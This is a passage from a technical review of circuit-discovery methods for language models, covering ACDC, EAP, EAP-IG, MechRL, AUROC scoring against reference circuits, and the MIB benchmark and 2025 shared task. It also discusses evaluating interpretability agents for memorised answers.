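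IBCircuit, the method of Bian and colleagues, learns similar weights but needs no counterfactual prompts. It blends each activation with random noise that has the same mean and variance as that activation across a batch of prompts. In the two-edge example, if every prompt in the batch gives a = b = 1, the variance is 0 and the noise is also 1, so replacing either edge or both changes nothing. Like mean ablation, the method can only detect information that varies across the prompts.

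### Information flow routes

*Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) proposed a method that doesn't intervene on the model. As Mueller and colleagues describe it, the method includes an edge if the sender's output vector is very similar to the receiver's input vector. The similarity suggests that the sender contributed much of the receiver's input. An ordinary forward pass on each prompt supplies both vectors, so the method needs no counterfactual prompts, gradients or repeated runs.

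The scores of a component's incoming edges sum to 1. In the example, a and b contribute equally to the input, so each scores 1/2 and the method keeps both. But the method would also give a high score to an edge that delivered a large vector that had no effect on the component's output, because it measures only what each edge contributes to the input.

*The Same But Different* (2024), a study of multilingual language models, reports that this method tends to find larger circuits with more generic components than path patching does. This is expected because components that process grammar or punctuation contribute to the input on every prompt, and the method has no counterfactual prompt with which to subtract their contributions.

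### Four choices that shape the result

Before running most of these methods, a user has to choose a graph, counterfactual prompts, a metric and a threshold. On a task with a published circuit, the user can try several settings and keep the one that recovers that circuit. This can make a method look more dependable than it is, because a new task has no published circuit to guide the choice.

**The graph** affects both a method's running time and what it can find. The ACDC run that took eight minutes on IOI treated each head as a single node, without separate queries, keys and values. For their study of gendered pronouns, Conmy and colleagues gave several token positions their own nodes. With this finer graph, they found that MLP 7 had an important role at the word "is", which a graph without positions could not have shown. It helps to know in advance which positions are worth separating,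 as researchers do on a familiar task.

**The counterfactual prompts** largely define the task, as Mueller and colleagues point out. For IOI, Conmy and colleagues replaced all the names with three unrelated ones, while Hanna and colleagues changed only the second "John" to another name. GPT-2 reads from left to right, so in Hanna and colleagues' setup every activation before the second "John" is the same on both prompts. Patching therefore can't detect anything the model does there, including the work of the previous-token heads at "went". As a result, IOI results from two papers can describe different circuits.

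Researchers can also tune the type of ablation. With counterfactual activations, ACDC did poorly on two compiled models, but with zero ablation it recovered both circuits perfectly at any threshold. On the docstring task, counterfactual activations worked better, giving 98 edges and a logit difference of 0.32, compared with 177 edges and −2.9 for zero ablation at the same threshold. Conmy and colleagues could tell which setting was better because they had reference circuits.

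**The metric** determines what the search preserves. When Conmy and colleagues used logit difference on IOI, some small circuits reached values above 15, compared with about 4 for the full model. These circuits put much more weight on the right name than the model does, so they don't describe it accurately. Searching on logit difference also never recovered the negative name movers. KL divergence avoided the first problem and was more reliable on most tasks, but the docstring task was again an exception.

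**The threshold** sets the size of the circuit. On IOI, ACDC with τ = 0.0575 returned nine heads, all in the published circuit. With τ = 0.00398, it returned 443 edges, which connected the negative heads but also heads outside the published circuit, such as 9.2 and 11.11. Someone who knew the published circuit might stop at the first result because it contains no apparent mistakes, but without that knowledge they would have no obvious reason to prefer it. Other methods require a similar choice, such as how many top-scoring edges to keep or what target to set for edge pruning.

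Bhaskar and colleagues used separate prompts for finding a circuit, choosing settings and testing the result, while earlier studies had tested circuits on the same prompts they used to find them. Separate prompts guard against a circuit that fits only a few sentences, but to test whether the settings suit other tasks, a researcher would have to choose them on some tasks and apply them unchanged to others.

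### Combining methods and checking signs

A fast method can narrow the search for a slower one. Syed and colleagues ran EAP on the docstring task and then ran ACDC on the remaining edges. The combination matched the reference circuit better than EAP alone. But the second method can't restore an edge that the first one removed. In the two-edge example, EAP would discard both edges before ACDC could test them, while EAP-IG would keep both and ACDC would then delete one.

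Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, tried two ways of combining methods. One averages the scores that EAP and the two versions of EAP-IG give each edge. The other starts edge pruning from EAP-IG's scores and trains for 1,000 steps. Averaging the edge pruning scores with the other three sets gave the best overall result. One benchmark score rose from 1.59 for EAP-IG alone to 1.83, while the other stayed at 0.03.

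They also describe the simple average of the three gradient methods as a consistent improvement, but on the private test set it did no better than EAP-IG on average and did worse on multiple-choice questions. They searched for the best edge-pruning settings separately for each pair of model and task, so the gains may be smaller on a task without such a search.

Edge pruning's masks indicate how much an edge matters, but not whether it helps or hurts performance. Mondorf and colleagues recovered this sign either from the original EAP-IG scores or from the gradient of a metric with respect to each mask. The sign matters when choosing edges, because selecting the highest positive scores gives a circuit that does the task well but leaves out components such as the negative name movers. Hanna and colleagues selected by absolute score to keep them.

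Signs can also help check noisy scores. A user can draw many random samples from the prompts, average each edge's score within each sample, and keep only the edges whose average nearly always has the same sign. This takes no further runs of the model if the scores for individual prompts were saved. But the filter can remove edges that matter. An edge that helps with one name order in IOI and hurts with the other might average near zero, so its sign would change from sample to sample.

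### MechRL: learning how to search

All the methods so far start again from nothing for each new behaviour. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, used reinforcement learning to train a single policy, a small network that chooses which edges to remove, and then applied it to behaviours it had not trained on. The model under study was GPT-2 small. A search goes like this:

1. EAP-IG scores every edge, and the 3,000 highest-scoring ones become the candidates.
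2. The policy receives a description of each candidate edge and its component, including the EAP-IG score, the layer and whether the edge is still present. It also receives the current faithfulness.
3. It removes 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, removes all the remaining edges out of one component, or stops. Removals are permanent.
4. One forward pass measures the faithfulness of what is left, however many edges the policy has just removed. The search then returns to step 2.

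Khadka defines faithfulness as f = 1 − KL/KL_cut, where KL_cut is the divergence when every edge is cut. The reward for each step is the increase in

Φ = w(1 − k/K) − λ max(0, t − f)

where k is the number of edges left, K is the number of candidates, and t is a target slightly below the faithfulness of the full candidate set. The first term rewards small circuits. The second penalises faithfulness below the target, and λ is large enough to make the target close to a strict requirement. In the two-edge example, this reward favours keeping one edge, because the other adds to the circuit's size but not to its faithfulness.

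Khadka trained the policy on twelve behaviours, four variants each of just three tasks (IOI, Greater-Than and docstring completion), and then tested it on seven others, including acronyms, gendered pronouns, country capitals and simple syllogisms. Without further training, it found a circuit of 628 edges with a faithfulness of 0.997 for gendered pronouns, and one of 1,175 edges with a faithfulness of 0.826 for the simple syllogism. Another 80 rounds of training on the syllogism alone reduced its circuit to 290 edges and raised the faithfulness to 0.92.

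The best evidence that the policy had learned something general is that it produced smaller circuits than policies trained from scratch on each new behaviour. After 200 rounds, the circuits from the policies trained from scratch were still 1.3 to 3.3 times as large as the pretrained policy's circuits after 80 rounds. Those circuits also contained most or all of the heads and MLPs that earlier studies had named (7 of 8 for acronyms, for example). This is weaker evidence, because a circuit of 500 edges is large enough to include most of the model's 156 heads and MLPs.

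Khadka compared the policy with ACDC and with a greedy search on EAP-IG scores, looking for circuits with a faithfulness of at least 0.9:

| Behaviour | ACDC edges | ACDC forward passes | EAP-IG edges | Policy edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 211 | 11,918 | 1,000 | 1,123 |
| Greater-Than | 84 | 4,383 | 100 | 464 |
| Docstring | 502 | 19,940 | 2,000 | 725 (f = 0.89) |
| Gendered pronoun | 67 | 4,155 | 100 | 390 |
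| Subject-verb agreement | 163 | 6,590 | 700 | 440 |
| Acronyms | 103 | 3,401 | 100 | 445 |
| Simple syllogism | 108 | 7,682 | Not reached | 290 |
| Opposite syllogism | 155 | 9,782 | 2,000 | 700 |
| Country capital | Not reached | 5,171 | Not reached | 650 (f = 0.89) |
| Multiple choice | 217 | 9,599 | 2,000 | 700 |

ACDC found a smaller circuit than the policy for nine of the ten behaviours. The comparison is slightly unfair to the policy, which often had a higher target. On IOI, for example, the policy's circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96 and ACDC's had 0.90.

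Each of the policy's searches takes about 2,500 forward passes, fewer than any ACDC run in the table. But its circuits for the seven new behaviours were found after the extra training, which adds about 40,000 passes per behaviour, more than ACDC used on any of them. Without the extra training, the policy would use an average of roughly 5,800 fewer passes per behaviour than ACDC, so it would take about 100 new behaviours to offset the 600,000 passes used in the original training. Khadka claims only that a model can learn a search procedure that transfers, not that the method reduces total computation.

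The policy adds something to the EAP-IG scores it starts from. On nine of ten behaviours, its circuit was at least as faithful as one built from the same number of top-scoring edges. Between 30% and 50% of the edges it kept had scores too low for that simpler circuit, and deleting them usually reduced faithfulness. Khadka attributes this to EAP-IG's weak correlation with the true effects and cites Hanna and colleagues, but they reported correlations above 0.8. A more likely reason is that the policy measures faithfulness after removing many edges together, so it can account for interactions that scoring each edge separately misses.

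The 3,000-edge limit also restricts which behaviours the policy can handle. Khadka left out induction because a faithful circuit for it in GPT-2 small required about 16,000 candidate edges.

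## Scoring a result against a published or known circuit

When a task has a reference circuit, researchers can check a method's output edge by edge. Conmy and colleagues treat this as a classification problem, in which the method classifies each edge in the model as inside or outside the reference circuit.

### Recall, precision and AUROC

Three rates measure how well a method's circuit matches the reference circuit. The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of the reference circuit's edges that the method included. The false positive rate is the share of edges outside the reference circuit that the method included. Precision is the share of the method's included edges that are in the reference circuit.

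In one run on Greater-Than, ACDC kept 68 edges of GPT-2 small, all of them in the published circuit, so its precision was 100%. That circuit has 262 edges, so recall was 68/262, or 26%. The ACDC paper reports in its abstract that all 68 edges were in the circuit, but gives the circuit's size only in an appendix.

The run still did far better than chance, since 68 random edges would include about 0.5 reference edges on average. The low recall is also partly due to how Conmy and colleagues listed the reference edges. Where the published diagram links two groups of components, they connected every member of one group to every member of the other, whether or not each connection matters. The run's 68 edges covered all five types of component in the circuit.

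A single run tests a method at only one threshold. A looser threshold usually finds more of the reference circuit but also includes more wrong edges. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes, and AUROC is the area under it. For a method that scores every edge, AUROC is the probability that a random edge in the reference circuit scores above a random edge outside the circuit, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

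ACDC returns a separate subgraph for each threshold instead of scoring edges, so Conmy and colleagues had to join the resulting points into an ROC curve. They did this pessimistically, giving a method no credit between two points for edges it had not found at the first. Under this rule, a method can get a low AUROC without preferring wrong edges. If the 68-edge circuit were ACDC's only result, the AUROC would be 0.26 even though the circuit contains no wrong edges. The actual AUROC for the settings that produced this circuit was 0.461.

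AUROC can also hide a large number of wrong edges. By Conmy and colleagues' count, GPT-2 small has 32,923 edges, of which 32,661 are outside the Greater-Than circuit. Suppose a method finds 80% of the reference edges, which is 210:

| False positive rate | Wrong edges | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 33 | 86% |
| 1% | 327 | 39% |
| 5% | 1,633 | 11% |

For studying the circuit, the first result would be useful and the last nearly useless. But raising the false positive rate at 80% recall from 1% to 5% would lower AUROC by only about 0.03 if the curves were otherwise the same. A report of a high AUROC should therefore also give the precision at the circuit size that someone would actually use.

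### ACDC against two earlier methods

Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with subnetwork probing (SP), which learns a mask over components, and with head importance score for pruning (HISP). HISP estimates each component's importance from gradients and keeps the highest-ranked ones. These are the AUROCs for edges when ablation used counterfactual activations:

| Task | Metric used in the search | ACDC | HISP | SP |
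|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | KL divergence | 0.982 | 0.805 | 0.937 |
| Greater-Than | KL divergence | 0.853 | 0.693 | 0.806 |
| IOI | KL divergence | 0.869 | 0.789 | 0.823 |
| Docstring | Task metric | 0.972 | 0.821 | 0.942 |
| Greater-Than | Task metric | 0.461 | 0.706 | 0.812 |
| IOI | Task metric | 0.589 | 0.836 | 0.707 |
| Compiled model, fraction of "x" | Task metric | 0.679 | 0.679 | 0.525 |
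| Compiled model, reversing a list | Task metric | 0.200 | 0.577 | 0.193 |

ACDC did best of the three methods on all three tasks with KL divergence, but worst on Greater-Than and IOI with the task metrics.

Scoring by edges disadvantages SP and HISP because they choose components and must then include every edge between them. Conmy and colleagues therefore also scored all three methods on components. ACDC still led on every task with KL divergence as the metric, but SP was slightly ahead on every language task with the task metrics.

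ACDC did poorly on the two compiled models, but zero ablation raised its AUROC to 1.000 on both. Token positions are the same in every prompt, so swapping in a counterfactual prompt can't reveal an edge that carries only positions, whereas zeroing removes that information directly. Conmy and colleagues had to scramble the position embeddings as well as swap prompts, and without this they recovered none of the components that depend only on position.

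The same change made ACDC worse on models trained on text. With KL divergence, its AUROC fell from 0.869 to 0.539 on IOI and from 0.853 to 0.701 on Greater-Than. SP's AUROC on Greater-Than also fell, from 0.806 to 0.163. A researcher who chose a type of ablation based on the compiled models would have chosen the wrong one for GPT-2.

Conmy and colleagues also checked for false positives without using a reference circuit. They shuffled the weights within each layer of the induction model so that it could no longer do the task, then ran the methods again. A good method should find no circuit in the shuffled model. But with zero ablation, HISP and SP still found subgraphs that brought the shuffled model's output closer to the original's, and SP did so to some extent with counterfactual activations too. These methods may therefore be more prone to finding circuits that don't exist.

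Syed and colleagues later scored EAP on the same three language tasks. EAP had the highest AUROC on two, and ACDC with KL divergence had the highest on the third. They concluded that EAP outperforms ACDC, partly because it is much faster.

### A different ranking on InterpBench

Gupta and colleagues repeated the comparison on the 16 main InterpBench models, where training had fixed the right answer in advance. They tested ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG, and SP with masks on either components or edges. ACDC had the best results overall:

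| Method compared with ACDC | Probability that ACDC's AUROC is higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.91 | 0.00006 |
| SP on components | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
| EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| SP on edges | 0.54 | 0.03 |

The middle column compares a random AUROC from ACDC's 16 with a random one from the other method's 16, so 0.5 would mean no difference. ACDC clearly beat EAP and the component version of SP. Its advantage over the edge version of SP is statistically significant but tiny. Gupta and colleagues say EAP-IG is as good as ACDC, but the test doesn't establish that, because with only 16 models it could miss a real difference.

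EAP's result is the opposite of what Syed and colleagues found on published circuits. Gupta and colleagues suspect that the InterpBench models' very small gradients are the cause.

Small gradients alone can't explain a low AUROC, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and shrinking every gradient by the same factor leaves that order unchanged. The more likely cause is that the gradients shrink unevenly across prompts. For 14 of the 16 tasks, Gupta and colleagues used cross-entropy as EAP's metric, and its gradient approaches zero as the model's probability for the right answer approaches 1. EAP's average would then come mostly from the few prompts on which the model is least certain.

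EAP-IG's result supports this explanation. EAP-IG also relies on gradients, but it takes them at points between the normal and counterfactual prompts, where the model is less certain of the answer. It did nearly as well as ACDC. EAP's poor result therefore probably comes in large part from how Gupta and colleagues trained the models and which metric they chose. Running EAP on the same models with logit difference would test this directly.

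The explanation fits SP less well. Both versions learn their masks from gradients, yet the edge version almost matched ACDC. The component version's main limitation is more likely that it can't remove edges individually.

The trained models were also harder than the compiled ones. ACDC's edge AUROC was higher on the trained version for only five tasks.

### When a better method gets a lower score

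Errors in the published circuit lowered ACDC's score on the docstring task. Heimersheim and Janiak had tested a circuit of eight heads. ACDC returned six heads, five of which were in that circuit, so its precision was 83% and its recall 63%. But Heimersheim and Janiak later added the sixth head, 1.0, themselves because it improved the circuit's performance. Two of the three heads that ACDC left out, 0.2 and 0.4, turned out to be irrelevant on these prompts. Scored against the corrected circuit of seven heads, the same ACDC output has a precision of 100% and a recall of 86%.

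IOI is a less certain example. In *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, O'Neill and Bui (2024) trained a small sparse autoencoder on head outputs from ten prompts, half of them corrupted. The autoencoder assigns each output a code, and the method picks the heads with many codes that occur only on uncorrupted prompts. The method had a higher AUROC than ACDC, SP and HISP on both IOI and Greater-Than.

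O'Neill and Bui's IOI circuit has 40 heads and the published one has 26, so at least 14 of the 40 count as errors and precision can't exceed 65%. Yet the larger circuit's logit difference was 3.62, close to the full model's 3.55, while the published circuit's was 4.11 under the same ablation. A random set of 40 heads from outside the larger circuit scored −2.23, so size alone doesn't explain the match. But O'Neill and Bui did not test the extra heads separately, and some may be real errors. They also used the published circuit to choose the threshold, which isn't possible on a new task.

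The reference circuits for IOI and Greater-Than, like the one for docstring, are probably missing components, because they do the task less well than the full model. When Conmy and colleagues ran their IOI reference circuit, its logit difference was 3.24, compared with 4.11 for the full model on the same prompts. The Greater-Than reference circuit had a probability difference of 72%, compared with 84% for the full model.

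Researchers can disagree about what a reference circuit contains. Gupta and colleagues found that patching GPT-2 small's first MLP changed the answer to IOI prompts 99.9% of the time. They say the reference circuit used to test ACDC doesn't include this MLP. Conmy and colleagues, who ran that test, say the circuit includes all connections between the MLPs and its heads.

### Scoring AI agents on published explanations

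Finding a circuit does not explain what each of its components does. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, by Tal Haklay and colleagues (March 2026), gave this task to an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The agent received the components of a published circuit and 20 prompts. For each component, it read experimental results, proposed hypotheses and designed new experiments until it reached a conclusion, which took 14.2 tool calls on average. Claude then grouped the components by function.

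Haklay and colleagues scored the agent on six published analyses: IOI in two models, Greater-Than, acronyms, coloured objects, and entity tracking, where a model has to remember which object is in which box. OpenAI's GPT-5 acted as judge and matched each of the agent's explanations to a human description. The agent often agreed with the human experts, but not consistently. A simpler system, in which Claude explained a fixed set of results in one pass, did about as well. The score covers only the final explanation, so the agent gets no credit for testing its ideas on new prompts.

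Some of the disagreements cast doubt on the human labels. In the published analysis of IOI in Pythia-160M, a small language model, head 2.6 is labeled a previous-token head. Haklay and colleagues tested the head on 150 passages of ordinary text and found that it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

In the entity-tracking circuit, 40 heads share the label "value fetcher", meaning they find the right object and copy it. Across 500 prompts, only 12 of the 40 gave the right object their highest attention more than half the time. Head 24.5 gave the right object its highest attention only 17% of the time, and its output pointed most strongly to a wrong object in 66% of cases. The group may still fetch the right object, but an agent that described head 24.5 accurately could be marked wrong for contradicting the label.

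### Memory or evidence

Claude may also have learned some of the answers in training. Haklay and colleagues asked it about the IOI circuit without running experiments or giving it web access, and it listed every head in the five main classes by number. It made a few mistakes, such as adding heads 1.4 and 2.2 to the duplicate-token class. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit.

The agent's work gave little sign of this. Claude never mentioned recognising the task, rarely used the original paper's terms, and did not reproduce the published analysis perfectly. Someone reading only its explanations could easily have mistaken them for new findings.

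A model can also take a shortcut by guessing a published circuit without recalling it. Claude said it did not recognise the entity-tracking circuit, but from one example prompt it guessed a mechanism broadly like the published one. There is a limited number of plausible ways to look up an object in a list of boxes, and a model trained on other circuit papers can guess the usual stages.

To find out whether Claude relied on its experiments, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results it received on IOI:

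shown result = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

The noise level α runs from 0, where the results are intact, to 1, where they are pure noise. If Claude were only reciting the paper, noise should make little difference to its accuracy. Accuracy barely changed up to α = 0.7, then dropped sharply.

The drop shows that memory alone can't account for the agent's answers, but it doesn't show how much memory contributed when the results were intact. At α = 0.7, 30% of the real signal remains, so an agent that sees many prompts might still make out the pattern, or it might be filling the gaps from memory. The drop at high noise also doesn't rule out memory at low noise, since Claude may recall the right role for a head but abandon it when the evidence contradicts it. Renumbering the heads would be a useful further test because it would stop Claude from recalling a head's role from its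 number while leaving the evidence intact.

### Swapping heads instead of comparing labels

Haklay and colleagues also proposed a score that needs no human explanations. If two heads do the same job, giving one head the other's weights should barely change the model's output. For each pair of heads, they swapped the weights that determine where a head attends and, separately, the weights that determine what it writes. The distance between the heads is the average change in the model's next-token probabilities over the two swaps.

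A good grouping puts heads with small distances together. For each head, let a be its average distance to the others in its group, and b its average distance to the nearest other group. The silhouette score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

It runs from −1 to 1, and higher is better. These are the averages over all heads:

| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent's groups | One-pass groups |
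|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The published groups always score higher than random ones, so the score reflects function to some extent. The agent's groups usually score between the two and vary widely between runs. On IOI in GPT-2 small, groupings with higher scores also tended to agree better with the published ones, with a rank correlation of 0.74, but in Pythia-160M the correlation was only 0.03.

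Even the published groups score low, at most 0.21. One possible reason is that heads in different layers receive information in different forms, so two heads could do the same job and still fail when their weights are swapped. Two heads with different jobs could also appear interchangeable if neither has much effect on the output, because swapping them would change little.

The test covers attention heads but not MLPs, which perform most of the computation in Greater-Than. It also scores only the grouping, so an agent could group the heads correctly, describe every group wrongly, and still get a perfect score. It takes the list of components as given, so it can't be used to check whether a discovery method found the right circuit. Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept.

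## Scoring by faithfulness when no circuit is known

Most behaviours have no published circuit, so researchers judge the circuits a method finds for them by faithfulness, which they can measure with only the model and some prompts. Hanna and colleagues argued for comparing circuits by faithfulness even when a published circuit exists, because a circuit can overlap heavily with the published one and still do the task badly.

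A faithfulness score applies to one circuit of one size. To compare methods, researchers also need shared tasks, a shared ablation and a way to combine results across sizes. Mueller and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) in 2025 to provide these.

### Tasks and models in MIB

MIB's circuit track has four tasks. Mueller and colleagues chose IOI and arithmetic because earlier researchers had studied them extensively, and the other two because they were less studied.

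| Task | Example | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | The Mary-and-John sentence | GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5, Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 |
| Arithmetic | "What is the sum of 13 and 25?" | Llama-3.1 |
| Multiple choice | "A box is brown. What color is a box?", with four lettered answers | Qwen-2.5, Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 |
| ARC, easy questions | Grade-school science, with four lettered answers | Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 |
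| ARC, hard questions | The same format | Llama-3.1 |

The multiple-choice prompts contain the answer, so the model only has to find it and give the right letter. ARC (the AI2 Reasoning Challenge) also requires some knowledge of science. The Qwen, Gemma and Llama models have 0.5, 2 and 8 billion parameters, respectively.

Mueller and colleagues kept only the combinations in which the model answers at least 75% of the prompts correctly. GPT-2 small, in which most published circuits were found, qualifies only on IOI, so it accounts for just one of the eleven combinations. They also added a fifth model, from InterpBench. Its circuit is known, so they score methods on it by AUROC.

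Every prompt has a fixed counterfactual prompt, so researchers can't choose counterfactuals that suit their method. There is also a private test set, which for IOI uses names and objects that don't occur in the public data. Entrants upload either their circuits or a score for every edge, and the organisers run the test. Each IOI test set has 1,000 prompts, but each multiple-choice test set has only 50.

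### CPR and CMD

MIB uses the faithfulness ratio f from the first section. The metric is the logit difference between the right answer and the answer that would be right for the counterfactual prompt. Ablation replaces activations with those from the counterfactual prompt, so it pushes the model towards the counterfactual answer.

Suppose the full model's average logit difference (right answer minus wrong answer) is 3 on the normal prompts and −3 on the counterfactual prompts. A circuit then has an average logit difference of −3 at f = 0, 0 at f = 0.5, and 3 at f = 1. At f = 0.4 the circuit has recovered 40% of the gap, but its average logit difference is −0.6, so the wrong answer still has the higher logit on average.

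To score a method, the organisers build nine circuits from its edge scores, containing at most 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the model's edges. They measure f for each and plot it against size. Two areas on this plot give the scores:

- **CPR**, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve. Higher is better.
- **CMD**, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and the line f = 1. Zero is best.

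Here is an example with only three sizes:

| Size | f | Distance of f from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

To approximate each area, multiply the width of each interval by the average of the values at its two ends:

CPR = 0.4 × (0.6 + 1.2)/2 + 0.5 × (1.2 + 1)/2 = 0.36 + 0.55 = 0.91

CMD = 0.4 × (0.4 + 0.2)/2 + 0.5 × (0.2 + 0)/2 = 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.17

If a method's circuits matched the model at every size, its CPR over this range would be 0.90 and its CMD would be 0. The CPR of 0.91 looks almost perfect because the smallest circuit is too weak and the middle one is too strong, and these errors nearly cancel. CMD adds the errors together whether a circuit is too weak or too strong.

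**A value of f above 1** means that the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does. With f = 1.2, the logit difference in the earlier example would be 4.2 instead of 3. This can happen when a circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers in IOI. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit in Pythia-70m with a faithfulness of 3.48 on one kind of ambiguous sentence. As the researchers added more components, faithfulness slowly and unevenly approached 1.

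Mueller and colleagues use two scores because researchers mean two different things by a circuit. CPR rewards a method for finding the components that help the model do a task well. CMD measures how well a method finds the smallest subgraph that behaves like the model, including its failures. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) points out that CMD may be more useful for explaining undesirable behaviour. CPR also has no upper limit, so it is hard to say what a good value is.

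The two scores for one method can also come from different circuits, so a method that does well on both may not have found any single circuit that does. On IOI in Gemma-2, the version of EAP-IG that blends token embeddings has a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04. If both came from the same circuits, f would average about 3.2 across sizes, and CMD would have to be at least 2.2. The circuits must therefore differ, even though the edge scores are the same. Choosing the edges with the most positive scores for CPR and those with the largest absolute scores for CMD would have this effect.

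Both scores depend mostly on large circuits, because sizes up to 2% of the edges take up only 2% of the horizontal axis. If a method's circuits had f = 0 at every size up to 2% and f = 1 from 5% upwards, its CMD would be only about 0.03, which is what several of the best methods score on IOI in GPT-2 small. But the published IOI circuit has about 3% of the model's edges, and Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits of 1–2%. A low CMD is therefore weak evidence that a method can find circuits small enough for a person to study.

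### What the benchmark found

These are averages over the eleven combinations of model and task, calculated from the scores that Arad and colleagues reproduce, along with the AUROC on the InterpBench model:

| Method | CMD | CPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blending token embeddings | 0.07 | 1.56 | 0.71 |
| EAP, counterfactual activations | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blending component outputs | 0.09 | 1.30 | 0.81 |
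| EAP, mean activations | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| Random scores | 0.72 | – | 0.44 |

The first version of EAP-IG has the best average on both faithfulness scores, though its lead over ordinary EAP on CMD is tiny. On the known circuit, it has the lowest AUROC of the four methods. MIB has only one model with a known circuit, so this result could be specific to that model, but it doesn't support the idea that higher faithfulness means better recovery of edges.

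The two EAP rows differ only in the ablation that the search approximates. Mueller and colleagues conclude that counterfactual activations work better than other common choices. However, MIB also uses counterfactual activations to test the circuits, which favours a search that uses them too. EAP did slightly better with mean activations on AUROC, which requires no further ablation to calculate. Part of the advantage of counterfactual activations may therefore come from using the same ablation in the search and the test.

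Node-level circuits mostly scored badly. Attribution patching on whole nodes had a CPR between 0.26 and 0.38 on eight of the eleven combinations. A method whose circuits had f = 0 at every tested size would still score about 0.25, because the curve rises to 1 for the full model.

The way MIB measures size explains some of this. A circuit that includes a node is counted as including all of that node's outgoing edges. In GPT-2 small, a head in the first layer has 409 outgoing edges, or 1.3% of the total, so a circuit limited to 1% of edges can't include even one such head. An edge-level method can keep only the few edges that matter. But node-level methods did better on multiple choice in Llama-3.1, where their CPR was 1.69, or 1.87 with integrated gradients, compared with 1.05 for the edge-level method that did best on average.

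Exact edge patching gave the most contradictory results. It had a CMD of 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small, among the best scores, and a CPR of 2.30, but its AUROC on the known circuit was 0.28, worse than random scores.

The AUROC calculation may be part of the reason. Random scores should give about 0.5 but gave 0.44, which suggests a pessimistic calculation like the one Conmy and colleagues used. Under such a calculation, a method loses points for every reference edge it scores as exactly zero, and exact patching gives zero to any edge with a backup. The reference circuits may also contain unnecessary edges. InterpBench circuits are known only at the level of whole heads, so a reference edge may lead to an input that the head doesn't use. Exact patching would lose points for correctly scoring that edge as zero.

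Whatever the cause, a researcher would have called exact patching one of the best methods based on the GPT-2 result alone, but rejected it based on the AUROC alone.

### The 2025 shared task

In 2025 the organisers of BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, invited teams to compete on MIB. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track. One team, Mondorf and colleagues, combined the scores of several existing methods.

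A second team, led by Yaniv Nikankin, kept the EAP-IG scores but changed how to choose edges from them. The team removed edges whose scores changed sign between random samples of the prompts. It then filled a fixed share of the circuit with the edges that had the most positive scores, and the rest with those that had the largest absolute scores. It also replaced the usual greedy construction with integer linear programming, which chooses all the edges together under constraints.

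The third team, led by Nicolò Brunello, scored entire paths from the input to the output instead of single edges. On IOI, this method had a CMD of 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.57 in Qwen-2.5. Tested only on GPT-2 small, it would have looked as good as any other method.

Arad and colleagues describe notable gains over earlier methods, but on CMD the gains mostly disappear with a like-for-like comparison. They label all their results as coming from the private test set. However, their figures for the EAP-IG baseline match the public-test figures that Mondorf and colleagues copied from MIB. Mondorf and colleagues also give this baseline's private-test scores, which are better:

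| CMD | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, public test | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, private test | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Nikankin's team, private test | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Mondorf's team, best method, private test | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Neither team clearly beat the baseline on the private set, and the differences on multiple choice come from only 50 prompts. On multiple choice in Llama-3.1, Nikankin's team had a CMD of 0.45, much worse than the baseline's public score of 0.14.

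Mondorf's team made more convincing gains in CPR. Its best method raised the private-test score on IOI in GPT-2 small from 1.89 to 2.43. But a CPR this far above 1 means that the circuits favor the right answer more strongly than the full model does, so the higher score doesn't show that the method describes the model better.

Arad and colleagues found no clear winner, because the ranking depends on the score. They did not compare running times, and several teams submitted results for only some of the models. The leaderboard stayed open after the competition. Wizwand's *Circuit Localization on General*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists the method GIM with an average CPR of 2.13, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG. It gives no CMD, so the comparison doesn't show whether GIM's circuits behave more like the model than EAP-IG's do.

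In MIB's second track, on causal variables, the method has to find where a model stores a particular quantity, such as the carried 1 in an addition. Researchers swap in the stored value from another prompt and check whether the answer changes as it should. Mueller and colleagues found that distributed alignment search, which uses supervised training to find the relevant directions in a layer's activations, generally worked best. Features from sparse autoencoders were usually no better than the ordinary dimensions of the activations. In the shared task, one team added non-linear functions to distributed alignment search and raised its average accuracy at isolating a city's country in Llama-3.1 from 58% to 70%. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible non-linear method can find a variable that the model doesn't use.

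### How the ablation changes the score

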